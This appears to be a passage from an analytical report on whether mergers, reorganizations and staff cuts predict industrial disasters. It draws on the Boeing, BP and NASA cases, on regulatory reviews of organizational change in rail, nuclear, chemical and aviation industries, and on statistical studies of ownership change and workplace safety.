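In September 2019 Boeing made its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the managers of individual programs, which is roughly what Andrew Hopkins had recommended for companies like BP. Boeing also set up a central product safety organization under Elizabeth Pasztor, who had previously been the lead administrator of the authorized representatives' unit. She knew the old system well, but an outsider could not tell from her appointment how much of it she would change.

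In 2022 Boeing announced that it would move its headquarters again, from Chicago to Arlington, Virginia, which is near the Pentagon and the FAA but even farther from Renton. If distance from the factories had caused the crashes, this move made the problem worse while Boeing was still carrying out its reforms. Kelly Ortberg, who became chief executive in August 2024, chose to work from Seattle, which suggests that he, at least, thought proximity mattered.

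On January 5, 2024, more than four years after the reforms took effect, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. Workers at Renton had removed the panel so that others could repair faulty rivets in the fuselage, which a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had built. Whoever put the panel back left out the four bolts that held it in place, and Boeing had no record of the removal. The engineers' new reporting line could hardly have prevented this, because the failure was in production and the 2019 reform was aimed at design. Pierson's warnings about rushed work at Renton and Hart-Smith's complaint about rework caused by suppliers' mistakes fit this accident better than they fit either crash.

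The following month, an expert panel that the FAA had convened on the orders of Congress reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees about safety culture. The panel thought that reorganizing the authorized representatives had made interference with them less likely, but that managers could still retaliate against them. After the accident, the FAA limited production of the 737 to 38 a month, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

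Staff survey results improved over the same period. In early 2025, 67 percent of employees were proud to work at Boeing, but only 42 percent had confidence in their senior leaders, and many feared retaliation if they raised concerns, according to Airways. Boeing adopted new corporate values that April. The old ones had included "crush bureaucracy", which employees ranked near the bottom of the values that mattered for the company's future, according to the Spokesman-Review's *Boeing sets new values after ‘brutal’ employee feedback*. By November, 79 percent were proud of the company, but they wanted leaders to listen and to spend more time on the factory floor, according to Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026).

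This is good news for Boeing, but pride had also recovered by 2006. Repeating the 2016 survey question about undue pressure and publishing the results would be more useful.

In December 2025 Boeing completed its purchase of most of Spirit AeroSystems, whose main plant, in Wichita, Boeing had sold in 2005. The purchase reversed part of the outsourcing that Hart-Smith had opposed, and it should make it easier for Boeing to find bad rivets before a fuselage reaches Renton. But it is also Boeing's largest merger in years, bringing in thousands of new employees and new managers who decide how inspections are assigned. Anyone who treats mergers as warning signs would have to count this one too, which is less than a year old as of late 2026.

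## How safety regulators came to review mergers and reorganizations

Regulators in several hazardous industries expect a company to assess the safety effects of a merger, reorganization or staff cut before carrying it out. The company has to work out who will do the safety work afterward, and in some industries an official checks the answer. This practice is called management of organizational change. It is more modest than treating every merger as a warning sign, which would produce many false alarms.

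### Railroads: accidents after the mergers of the 1990s

A series of very large mergers led to the American rule for railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railroad safety, and the Surface Transportation Board, which decides whether railroads may merge, argued for the rule in a joint proposal, *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, Acquisitions of Control* (1998).

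Union Pacific bought Southern Pacific in 1996. According to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the merged company then shed at least 1,500 workers, partly by paying experienced Southern Pacific employees to leave. The company also let Union Pacific crews run trains on Southern Pacific territory without training them in the local operating rules. Dispatchers were poorly trained too, and the two companies' databases were incompatible. Trains backed up in Texas, supervisors and crews were overworked, and accidents rose. The FRA blamed managers who had focused on cutting labor and meeting productivity goals.

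This links a merger to accidents more directly than anything in the Boeing case does, partly because trouble followed within months. People who knew the territory had left, and their replacements did not know it.

The FRA's other examples are weaker. In February 1996, soon after Burlington Northern merged with the Santa Fe, a freight train derailed at Cajon Pass in California, killing the conductor and the brakeman. A device that should have let the engineer apply the brakes from the rear of the train had not worked properly. The FRA complained that field officials knew about such faults and headquarters did not. But the FRA also wrote that Burlington Northern's practices before the merger had not ensured that crews used the equipment correctly, so the merger can hardly have created the problem.

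The FRA also criticized Wisconsin Central, a regional railroad that bought a smaller neighbor in 1995. So many of the neighbor's employees had left that Wisconsin Central sent its own managers to repair track and drive trains there. The agency called the accident rate "static", although it fell 24 percent in a year, from 13.79 to 10.54 per million train miles. The managers may well have neglected their supervisory duties, but the accident figures do not show that this did any harm.

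One hazard from the Burlington Northern merger was clearly new. Railroads identify trains by the company's initials and the locomotive's number. The merged company told crews to use "BNSF" for all trains, so two locomotives with the same number at the two old companies could now have the same name. Someone could have found this problem by comparing the companies' rulebooks before the merger, and regulators wanted railroads to do that kind of work.

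### What a safety integration plan contains

CSX and Norfolk Southern wrote the first plans when they bought the railroad Conrail and divided it between them. According to the final rule (Federal Register, 2002), both chief executives later told the Surface Transportation Board that they had run into safety difficulties even though they had the plans and could learn from earlier mergers. The FRA cited this as a reason to require plans, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that plans are enough.

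The railroads' trade association accepted plans for mergers between the largest railroads but wanted only the Board to approve them. Guilford Transportation, a smaller railroad company, opposed the whole idea, arguing that merging railroads would police themselves because unsafe operation costs money. Union Pacific's experience is good evidence against that argument, since it had strong financial reasons to avoid the problems in Texas and still lost a great deal of money there.

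The agencies narrowed the rule by dropping passenger railroads, new lines and mergers between mid-sized companies. It still covered mergers between Class I railroads (the largest) and mergers that combined a Class I railroad's operations with those of a mid-sized railroad.

eCFR's *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, and Acquisitions* (2002) currently requires a railroad to file a safety integration plan within 60 days of applying to merge. The plan must cover twelve subjects, including track inspection, dispatching, hazardous materials and computer systems. For each, the railroad describes how the companies differ now, how the merged company will work, the steps in between, the money and people assigned to those steps, and a timetable.

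Two of the subjects directly concern structural change. Under "corporate culture", the railroad must describe how the companies' safety practices differ and how it will combine them. Under "personnel staffing", it must give the current and proposed numbers of employees in eight functions, including the management of safety programs, wherever their duties will change.

The FRA approves a plan if it gives "a reasonable assurance of safety at every step of the transaction". The FRA cannot veto the merger itself, which is up to the Board. But if the Board approves the merger, the railroad must follow the plan until integration is complete, and the FRA can penalize it if it doesn't. The FRA reports to the Board on progress for at most five years.

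### Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern

Union Pacific now wants to buy Norfolk Southern for $85 billion and create the first coast-to-coast freight railroad in the United States. In their *Safety Integration Plan* (2026), filed on April 30, the companies propose to integrate over three years and predict no harm to safety. They point out that their networks meet end to end and barely overlap, so they have less duplicate track and staff to eliminate than many merging railroads. This argument is reasonable, and the limited overlap distinguishes this merger from some earlier ones.

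The companies' staffing forecast, with the three years added together, looks like this.

| Function | Current jobs | Created | Abolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train crews | 21,916 | 1,698 | 928 |
| Yard controllers | 445 | 0 | 27 |
| Dispatchers | 630 | 0 | 33 |
| Track maintenance | 8,854 | 36 | 9 |
| Car and locomotive maintenance | 5,719 | 651 | 148 |
| Signal maintenance | 2,786 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazardous materials managers | 17 | 0 | 0 |
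| Safety managers | 40 | 0 | 0 |

An outsider can learn more from this table than from the merger announcement. Total employment in these jobs would rise by 1,240, but the railroad would cut 33 dispatchers, about 5 percent, over three years because it expects Norfolk Southern's dispatchers to become as productive as Union Pacific's. Dispatching was one of the functions that went wrong in both big mergers of the 1990s. The cut is small and may be harmless, but it gives a reviewer something specific to ask about.

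The number of safety managers stays at 40, which is only partly reassuring. Norfolk Southern's chief safety officer reports to the chief operating officer, so he does not meet this report's definition of an independent safety check. The companies say they will review both safety departments after the merger to decide how to integrate one into the other. The rule requires them to count safety managers but does not specifically require them to say who those managers will report to, and at Texas City the reporting line mattered at least as much as the headcount.

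Much of the plan is similarly provisional. An appendix gives dates and resources for the main work, but the companies often say they will assess both railroads' programs later and choose the best features. One promising item is a confidential system for reporting near misses, which Norfolk Southern is trying out and Union Pacific expects to join.

The Board has not decided whether to allow the merger. It rejected the first application as incomplete in January 2026. In May it accepted a revised one but suspended the case until the companies supplied more information. It restarted the review on August 18 and said it had made no finding on the merits (Surface Transportation Board, *STB Adopts Procedural Schedule for Consideration of UP-NS Merger*, 2026). On September 21, Chiem's *STB Denies Bid To Halt UP-Norfolk Southern Merger Review* (2026) reported that the Board had refused requests from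 rival railroads and large customers to halt the review.

Opponents' comments were due on November 18. Two days later, Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern were resisting a request from a competitor, Canadian Pacific Kansas City, to end the review, according to RTTNews' *Union Pacific, Norfolk Southern Say Looking Forward To STB's Continued Evaluation* (2026). Canadian Pacific Kansas City accused Union Pacific's chief executive of giving a speech in which he threatened commercial retaliation against the deal's opponents. He said he had been joking and apologized. The Justice and Transportation departments had until December 3 to file preliminary comments, according to Mondaq's *All Aboard! Surface Transportation Board (STB) Issues Procedural Schedule* (2026). The companies' replies are due in February 2027, and the Board has not yet set a hearing date.

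### Nuclear power: a baseline of posts and skills

Nuclear regulators worried more about operators cutting staff costs than about mergers. *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers*, from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), describes operators who saw staffing as a cost they could control. They were cutting jobs, changing reporting structures and giving more work to contractors, much as NASA had done with the Shuttle. The agency warned that such changes could affect how a plant manages safety if they were badly planned or carried out.

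In 2003 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency published *Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry*, a twelve-page report usually called INSAG-18. It was written for senior regulators and for the directors and senior executives who decide on changes. This was a sensible choice of readers, since a plant manager can rarely refuse a reorganization that the board has ordered. The group had no power to compel anyone, but it advised operators to sort proposed changes by their importance to safety and to examine the transition as carefully as the final arrangement.

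Britain can. Every nuclear site there operates under a license with standard conditions, and Licence Condition 36 obliges the operator to control any change to its structure or resources that might affect safety. ONR, the country's nuclear regulator, has its inspectors judge both the operator's procedures and whether it follows them. In outline, an operator that wants to cut or move posts goes through these steps:

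1. It keeps a "nuclear baseline", which ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* describes as the operator's demonstration that its structure, staffing and skills are sufficient to manage safety. It has to exist before anyone proposes a cut.
2. It looks for weak points in the baseline, such as a subject that only one person understands, and finds ways to protect against them. The Nuclear Institute's *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025), the industry's own guide, treats this as a routine task.
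3. When managers propose a change, they compare it with the baseline and classify it by how much harm it could do if they got it wrong.
4. They write a justification, which should show who will take over each safety duty. More serious changes get closer scrutiny, and the regulator can demand the documents and order the operator to halt.
5. The operator makes the change, checks that the new arrangement works and updates the baseline.

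The most useful part is the baseline, an agreed list of the posts and skills that safe operation requires. NASA's leaders and their critics had no such list when they argued in 1995 about cutting the Shuttle workforce. Without one, an organization can make ten small cuts and find each acceptable compared with the year before.

A baseline might not have saved the jobs, since NASA's own review endorsed the cuts. The British condition is stronger mainly because a regulator that gains nothing from the savings can stop the change.

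### Chemicals and oil: advice in Britain, a memo in America

Britain's Health and Safety Executive published guidance in 2003 on reorganizations at chemical plants and other sites with major hazards. Managers are supposed to work in three stages: prepare for the change, assess the risks, then carry it out and monitor the results. They should list the safety-related tasks in the old organization and assign each to a named person in the new one. They should also walk through some emergencies to see whether the smaller crew could detect the problem and respond in time. Companies have a general legal duty to protect their workers and the public, but oil, gas and chemical firms have no equivalent of Licence Condition 36.

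In the United States, process safety rules have long required a review when a plant changes its chemicals, equipment or procedures. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted these rules to cover organizational changes explicitly. The Board investigates accidents but cannot write rules, so the decision was up to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

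OSHA responded in 2009 with a memorandum telling its regional offices that the existing rule already covers an organizational change if it alters the equipment or procedures of a hazardous process. This interpretation leaves out much of what happened at Texas City, because a company can move process safety staff to a less influential department without changing any written procedure. In 2013 OSHA asked for public comments on covering organizational change explicitly, and it was still collecting views in 2022. California has required its refineries since 2017 to assess certain staff cuts and changes in duties before making them.

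A written requirement does not guarantee a serious review either, as BP's loosely followed policy at Texas City had shown.

### Aviation and defense

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers structural changes when deciding where to send inspectors. It rebuilt its airline inspection system after a ValuJet plane crashed in Florida in 1996, killing all 110 people aboard. ValuJet had grown very fast and contracted out much of its maintenance. Under the rebuilt system, inspectors assessing an airline consider mergers, rapid growth, layoffs and management turnover alongside technical matters such as the condition of the fleet. A worrying assessment can lead to more inspections or change what inspectors examine.

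Of all these approaches, this comes closest to using structural change as a leading indicator. It also does the least harm when it is wrong, because a false alarm takes up some inspectors' time and the airline keeps flying. But these factors apply only to airlines. Boeing's merger was a matter for other parts of the FAA, and the agency was giving Boeing more responsibility for approving its own designs in years when this logic might have called for closer scrutiny.

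In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that leaders should change an organization's structure only after thinking carefully about unintended effects. A more complicated structure can fail in new ways. Errors become more likely at first, while old and new habits compete, and institutional memory disappears as people and records move. The board still told NASA to reorganize, because it thought the existing structure was itself a source of danger. Its warning therefore applies to safety reforms as much as to cost cutting. It also fits the case of BP, which reorganized its Gulf drilling staff shortly before the Macondo blowout.

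In Britain, Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, reached similar conclusions in the Nimrod Review of 2009. A Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft had caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, probably because fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard were killed. Haddon-Cave found that the Ministry of Defence had gone through years of "organisational trauma" after a 1998 defense review, as it merged departments and aimed to cut logistics costs by 20 percent. He argued that these changes had distracted the people responsible for keeping the aircraft safe, and drew explicit parallels with Columbia.

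The Nimrod case has the same weakness as the foam case, because the dangerous arrangement of pipes dated from decades before the cuts and nobody had dealt with it when there was more money. However, the ministry had one particularly good chance to find it between 2001 and 2005, when BAE Systems and the ministry's own Nimrod team prepared a formal safety assessment of the aircraft. Haddon-Cave judged that they did it very badly. His account therefore identifies a specific check that failed while the organization was in turmoil, which the House staff's account of the Boeing merger does not. It does not prove that a settled ministry would have done better. The government responded with another structural change, setting up a separate military aviation regulator in 2010.

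### Whether the reviews work

Under each of these regulators, a structural change such as a merger or a staff cut leads someone to examine particular jobs, skills and checks. That is much easier to justify than a forecast, and none of the regulators claims to know that the change will lead to an accident. The railroad rule sets no number of predicted deaths above which a merger fails, and a British inspector does not have to estimate how likely a reorganization is to end in disaster. The FAA's factors only change what its inspectors look at.

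It is harder to say whether this prevents accidents, because major accidents are rare and a rule that covers a whole industry leaves no similar companies to compare. The railroad rule has hardly been tested, since only one pair of Class I railroads has merged since it took effect in 2002 (Canadian Pacific and Kansas City Southern, in 2023). The two chief executives' testimony after Conrail suggests that a plan does not prevent problems, but nobody knows how much worse the integration would have gone without one.

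Regulators could collect better evidence without waiting for accidents. They could publish how often a review led a company to keep a post it had planned to cut, or to delay a move until replacements had finished training. If reviews almost never changed a company's plans, that would be a good reason to think they were just paperwork.

The reviews also concentrate on problems during the transition, when crews do not know the rules and computer systems do not match. The FRA reports on a merger for at most five years, but the Texas City explosion and the 737 MAX crashes happened more than five years after the relevant mergers. A slow decline of the sort Rasmussen described might never trigger a review, because no one would propose it as a change.

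Even so, a review of the Amoco merger like the one the railroad rule requires would have made BP write down what would happen to Amoco's central process safety group, so a regulator would have seen in 1999 that BP planned to break the group up. The review would probably not have covered the blowdown drums at Texas City, since the merger did not change them.

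## Whether structural change predicts accidents: comparison firms and statistics

Anyone who wants to use a merger as a warning sign needs to know how often mergers end in disaster, and we can't learn that from the histories of NASA, BP and Boeing. A regulator can review a merger without knowing that rate.

### The three cases side by side

The table lists the structural changes that critics most often connect to the accidents. "None identified" means only that the main investigators and the best-known critics did not name one.

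| Structural change | Date | Accident and lead time | Recorded objection | Check removed or weakened | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA cuts Shuttle jobs and hires a single operations contractor | Contract signed October 1996 | Columbia, 6 years | Safety panel and José Garcia, 1995 | More than half of mandatory inspection points | Job cuts stopped in 2000 |
| NASA returns Shuttle control to Houston | February 1996 | Columbia, 7 years | Bryan O'Connor resigned | Control by headquarters | 2002, before the accident |
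| BP makes site managers answerable for targets across the company | From 1995 | Macondo, 15 years | Criticism from Britain's safety regulator, 2003 | None identified | Partial, from 2005 |
| BP breaks up Amoco's safety department | 1999 | Texas City, 6 years | One refinery leader refused part of a cost cut made at about the same time | Central process safety group | Partial, after the explosion |
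| Boeing merges with McDonnell Douglas | August 1997 | 737 MAX, 21 years | Strike in 2000; Hart-Smith on outsourcing, 2001 | None identified | None |
| Boeing moves its headquarters to Chicago | 2001 | 737 MAX, 17 years | None identified | None identified | None; a second move in 2022 |
| Boeing engineers acting for the FAA start reporting to Boeing managers | 2009 | 737 MAX, 9 years | Complaints of undue pressure in a 2016 survey | Engineers' direct line to the FAA | Partial, after the crashes |

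### Where to start the clock

The lead time for the first 737 MAX crash depends on the starting event. The crash came 21 years after the merger, seven years after Boeing launched the airplane in August 2011, and 19 months after the FAA certified it. The launch was necessary for the crash, but it was not a structural change because it did not alter who made decisions at Boeing.

The lead times for Columbia and Macondo also depend on the event from which they are measured. Columbia's is 12 years from NASA's first announced savings, 14 months from the appointment of an administrator with orders to control costs, and only months from the relocation of the debris analysts. Macondo's is 15 years from Browne's company-wide reorganization and about three months from the reshuffle of BP's drilling staff.

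A sensible rule would be to count the years before an accident from when a particular check weakened, because the structural change could not have made the accident harder to prevent before then. For Boeing, the count would start in 2009, not 1997.

Long lead times also make it too easy to find a structural change before an accident. If BP's ten changes in 37 years had come at random, any given day would have had a 74 percent chance of falling within five years after one of them. For a window of 21 years, the standard people apply to Boeing's merger, the chance is 99.7 percent. BP would then have been under a warning almost permanently, and an observer could not have used it to judge when to worry.

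### What three disasters can't show

Calculating a false-alarm rate requires knowing how many organizations restructured and then had no disaster. This report covers NASA, BP and Boeing because they had disasters, so reading more about them won't provide that number.

All three organizations restructured before their accidents. But almost every large organization restructures within any given decade, so the same pattern would probably appear even if restructuring were harmless.

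The fact that all three organizations restructured before their accidents is weak evidence that restructuring usually precedes disasters. If only 37 percent of organizations that suffer disasters had restructured beforehand, three picked at random would still all have restructured about 5 percent of the time, so a sample of three can't rule out a figure that low with much confidence. These three also weren't picked at random. They became standard examples partly because their reorganizations were already notorious, and a disaster at a company that had kept the same structure for thirty years would not have made the list. Hindsight adds to the problem, because once people know that an accident happened, the decisions before it look more ominous than they did at the time.

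### Other merged companies

Like BP, other oil companies merged around the turn of the century. Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, Chevron with Texaco in 2001, and Conoco with Phillips in 2002. In the two decades after merging, none of the three merged companies had an accident at a refinery or well as deadly as Texas City.

Chevron and ExxonMobil also had serious accidents. In 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and the fire led about 15,000 people to seek medical care. In 2015 an explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, threw debris close to a tank of hydrofluoric acid, and a release could have poisoned the neighborhood. Still, nearly all the willful violations that inspectors cited at refineries between 2007 and 2010 were at BP, though the inspectors had been looking harder there.

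TotalFina's takeover of Elf in 2000 fits the theory better. In September 2001, a fertilizer plant in Toulouse that had belonged to Elf exploded, killing about 30 people. But the explosion came so soon after the takeover that the plant's hazards probably predated it.

Boeing is harder to match with a comparison firm. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995 but no longer made airliners. Airbus became a single company in 2001, after decades as a partnership of national manufacturers. In 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the crew lost control, killing all 228 people aboard. Few people blame that crash on how Airbus was put together, but if Boeing had built the airplane, somebody would surely have blamed its merger with McDonnell Douglas.

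NASA's nearest equivalent is the Russian space program, whose funding collapsed in the 1990s, falling far more than the Shuttle's. Its Mir space station had a fire and a collision in 1997, but the program lost no crew in that decade or the next. Russia's Soyuz capsule was simpler than the Shuttle, so this record doesn't show that NASA's cuts were harmless.

These examples show that companies can merge, and space programs can lose much of their funding, without an accident as deadly as those in the famous cases. They can't show how often accidents follow such changes, because they cover only a few well-known organizations.

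### Studies of new owners

Economists have studied large groups of workplaces, some of which got new owners, to see what happened to safety at all of them. Most use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how safety changed at the workplaces with new owners, then subtract the change over the same years at similar workplaces that kept their owners. This removes the effect of trends common to all the workplaces, such as better equipment, but it can't fully remove the effect of whatever led buyers to choose the ones they bought.

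American nuclear power provides an unusually large test. After many states deregulated their electricity markets in the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, according to *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011). Critics expected the new owners to cut corners because they relied on market prices instead of the regulated, cost-based prices the utilities had charged.

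Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reported fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes, fewer serious enforcement actions and less exposure of workers to radiation. The reactors also produced more electricity. She argues that owners improved maintenance because an outage now cost them a lot of profit. She adds that this effect depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant, and that it might not hold at a plant about to close permanently.

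The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered flaws in the data and methods of this research. The effect on emergency shutdowns became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Critics of the sales had predicted that they would make reactors more dangerous, but neither side found that they had.

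Private equity buyouts resemble the changes that worried people at BP and Boeing even more closely. The new owners usually load the company with debt and cut jobs, and some replace the chief executive. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, examined 244 American public companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. They linked these companies to 13,452 workplaces in government injury records and compared those workplaces with others of similar size in the same industries.

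Between the four years before a buyout and the four years after it, injuries per employee fell by 11 to 15 percent of their earlier average. Inspectors who arrived unannounced also found violations less often, which suggests that the fall wasn't just managers reporting fewer injuries. Job losses were concentrated at workplaces where injuries were already rare, so the buyers may mostly have removed office staff. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information and monitored every level of the company more closely.

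Treating buyouts as a danger sign would therefore have been wrong on average. But injuries fell less at companies that replaced their chief executive, and probably also at those that took on the most debt. A single buyout can include some changes that improve safety and others that harm it.

*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) found the opposite in coal mining. It covered 4,257 American mines, some of which passed from private owners to publicly traded companies. After such a change, violations that could lead to improbable accidents rose by nearly 57 percent, while violations involving the most probable dangers did not increase. Deaths rose about fourfold relative to the sample average. Coal output per hour of work rose by 13 percent, and the extra violations were concentrated at the mines where it rose most.

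The mine managers seem to have used up a margin of safety that they didn't expect to need soon, much as Rasmussen's model of drift predicts. This is the most worrying of the studies because rare accidents are the kind that matter here. But it is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and only 68 of the 1,411 mine owners were ever public companies.

The coal and buyout results are compatible, because both studies found that safety was worse under public ownership. A buyout takes a company off the stock market, while these mines moved onto it. If public ownership explains both results, the direction of the change matters more than the fact that ownership changed. Gilje and Wittry found that safety worsened only in years when coal prices were falling, which is when managers have the most trouble persuading distant shareholders that poor results are not their fault.

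They also found an effect only at mines near the company's headquarters. They think private owners take more care of mines near their homes, and that this care disappears when a public company takes over. This slightly supports the complaint about Boeing's move to Chicago, though the salaried executives of a public company are not much like owners who live near their own mine.

Hospital mergers are common enough for researchers to study hundreds of them. Patients' ratings of their experience fell from roughly the 50th percentile to the 41st at 246 American hospitals acquired by other hospitals or hospital systems between 2009 and 2013, compared with 1,986 hospitals that kept their owners. Death and readmission rates did not change significantly. However, Jiang, Fingar and colleagues (2021) found in *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* that deaths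 from heart attacks, heart failure, strokes and pneumonia fell more at 172 rural hospitals that merged than at 266 that stayed independent.

Private equity's record in hospitals is worse. A September 2025 study by Sneha Kannan and colleagues compared 49 hospitals that private equity firms had acquired with 293 similar ones (HealthDay, 2025). After the acquisitions, deaths rose by 7 per 10,000 emergency department visits, or 13 percent (Campus Safety Magazine). The acquired hospitals had also cut staffing and salaries heavily, which the researchers consider the likely cause, according to Harvard Medical School.

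Intensive care units at the same hospitals also lost staff, but Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reported no significant difference in deaths in those units. The hospitals also transferred more patients elsewhere, especially sicker ones, which makes the intensive care result hard to interpret.

Private equity owners appear to have made workers safer in one study and patients less safe in another. The studies cover different industries and years, so the contrast may mean nothing. Or companies may bear more of the cost when their own employees get hurt than when patients do.

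Control over a company can also shift without a sale. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain power over its spending. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), another working paper, concludes that workplace safety then gets worse for rank-and-file employees because the lenders press the company to cut costs.

In these studies, harm appeared after a change of ownership when the people in control had a strong reason to cut costs and somebody else bore most of the risk. The studies do not support a general rule that new owners make a workplace more dangerous.

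### Shortage of money and pressure from targets

NASA's reorganization came with shrinking budgets and BP's with cost targets, so financial pressure may explain more about the accidents than structure does. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a fairly typical difference, its accident rate the next year was about 7 percent lower. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

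Rose's estimate was even larger when she compared each airline only with its own past. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because good managers are better at both profit and safety. The effect was strongest at small airlines, and she found no clear effect at the largest ones, so her study is limited evidence about companies the size of BP or Boeing.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, looked at 2,251 companies in many industries between 2002 and 2009. Where debt was higher by a typical amount, injuries in the following year were 5.6 percent higher. They warn that this is not strong evidence that debt causes injuries, so they also examined three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety:

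- In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a much lower tax rate, which gave some of them a windfall.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
- Oil prices rose and fell sharply, which changed how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses. Only 19 companies were in this position.

Injuries mostly fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. A typical increase in cash flow reduced the injury rate by an estimated 8 to 12 percent. An unrelated cause would have to produce the same pattern in all three events by coincidence, so the evidence that money has some effect is fairly good. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, but it was smaller and did not compare each workplace with its own past.

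Cohn and Wardlaw mention the Texas City explosion as an example of cost-cutting that damaged safety. The refinery was very profitable and its managers were under pressure to meet a target, so it is not a good example of a company short of money.

Two studies examine that pressure directly. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found that companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries than companies that missed them or beat them easily. The same companies also had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), which reprints the researchers' summary, gives a sample of 868 companies from 2002 to 2011 and puts the increase in injuries at 5 to 15 percent. Magelssen (2017) puts it at about 12 percent.

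Madsen found a similar pattern at 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, for every 10 percent an airline's profit was above or below its goal, an accident was 7 percent less likely. This conflicts with Rose, who would expect the least profitable airlines to be the most dangerous. Perhaps managers who know they will miss a target by a wide margin stop taking risks to reach it.

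If so, an observer should worry about a barely achievable target at least as much as about a reorganization. Examples of such targets are NASA's launch date for the space station's Node 2, the 25 percent cost cut at Texas City, and Boeing's goal of requiring no simulator training for MAX pilots.

### Injuries are not catastrophes

Most of these studies count common harms. Caskey and Ozel, Cohn and Wardlaw, and the buyout study rely mainly on workplace injuries, which usually come from falls, overexertion or contact with objects. Hausman counts fires, unplanned power changes and enforcement actions at plants that never had a meltdown. The hospital studies count individual deaths and patients' opinions.

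The injury figures can be very misleading. A researcher using them would have classified the Texas City refinery as a safe workplace just before it exploded.

Researchers use such measures because catastrophes are too rare to analyze. Hausman calls the risk of a catastrophe "not directly measurable" and presumes that it rises and falls with the smaller events. Fatal airline accidents are far more common than accidents like Macondo, but Rose's estimates for them were still imprecise, even with thirty years of records on airlines that averaged one fatal accident every six years.

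The studies also cover short periods. Cohn and colleagues followed injuries for four years after a buyout, and Rose looked one year ahead. Both would probably miss damage that took a decade to surface, so they don't rule out that a merger caused a crash 21 years later.

They are much better evidence against the broader claim that restructuring normally damages safety. If it did, some of that damage should appear as injuries, shutdowns or deaths within a few years, and in several of these samples it does not.

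### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with made-up numbers shows how much an observer could learn from a structural change under favorable assumptions. Of 100 companies in hazardous industries, 60 restructure over some period. Three companies suffer a disaster, and all three are among the 60.

Suppose ten of the 100 companies show a narrower sign, which is removing or weakening an independent safety check despite an on-the-record objection from someone who knows the work. Those ten include two of the three companies that suffer disasters.

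| Companies | Disaster | No disaster | Total | Share with a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 97 | 100 | 3% |
| Restructured | 3 | 57 | 60 | 5% |
| Did not restructure | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| Removed a check over an objection | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20% |
| Did not remove a check over an objection | 1 | 89 | 90 | 1.1% |

Learning that a company has restructured raises the estimated risk of a disaster only from 3 percent to 5 percent. All three companies that had disasters had restructured, but so had 57 of the other 97, or 59 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.7 (100 percent divided by 59 percent), meaning restructuring was that many times as common among companies that had disasters as among those that did not. An observer who raised the alarm at every restructuring would catch all three disasters but also raise 57 false alarms.

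The risk rises to 20 percent for companies that show the narrower sign. It appears in 67 percent of the companies with disasters and 8 percent of the others, a ratio of about 8. The observer would now give eight false alarms and miss one disaster. Four out of five alarms would still be wrong, so an alarm would justify sending an inspector but not closing the company.

Even in this favorable example, the broad sign might also have no predictive value. If three of the 100 companies had disasters purely by chance, there would be about a 21 percent chance that all three were among the 60 that restructured. There would be only about a 2.6 percent chance that at least two were among the ten with the narrower sign. The second result looks more convincing, but it counts as evidence only if the observer defined the sign before learning which companies had disasters.

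With so few disasters, a single company can change the result. If only one of the three had removed a check over an objection, and the number of companies with that sign stayed at ten, their risk would be 10 percent and the ratio about 3.6. If all three had, the risk would be 30 percent and the ratio about 14.

### The narrower sign in the three histories

NASA fits the narrower sign. It cut inspections of the contractor's work in the mid-1990s, although its safety panel and a senior engineer had warned against relying less on them, and it moved control to Houston over O'Connor's objection. Even here, the link to the accident is weak, because NASA was mistakenly accepting foam loss before it made either change.

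BP only partly fits the pattern of structural change before an accident, and it does so for the Texas City explosion rather than Deepwater Horizon. BP dismantled Amoco's central safety group before Texas City, but the best-documented protest from that time was about the cost target rather than this change. Before Deepwater Horizon, BP was strengthening some of its checks, so this indicator would have suggested that risk was falling.

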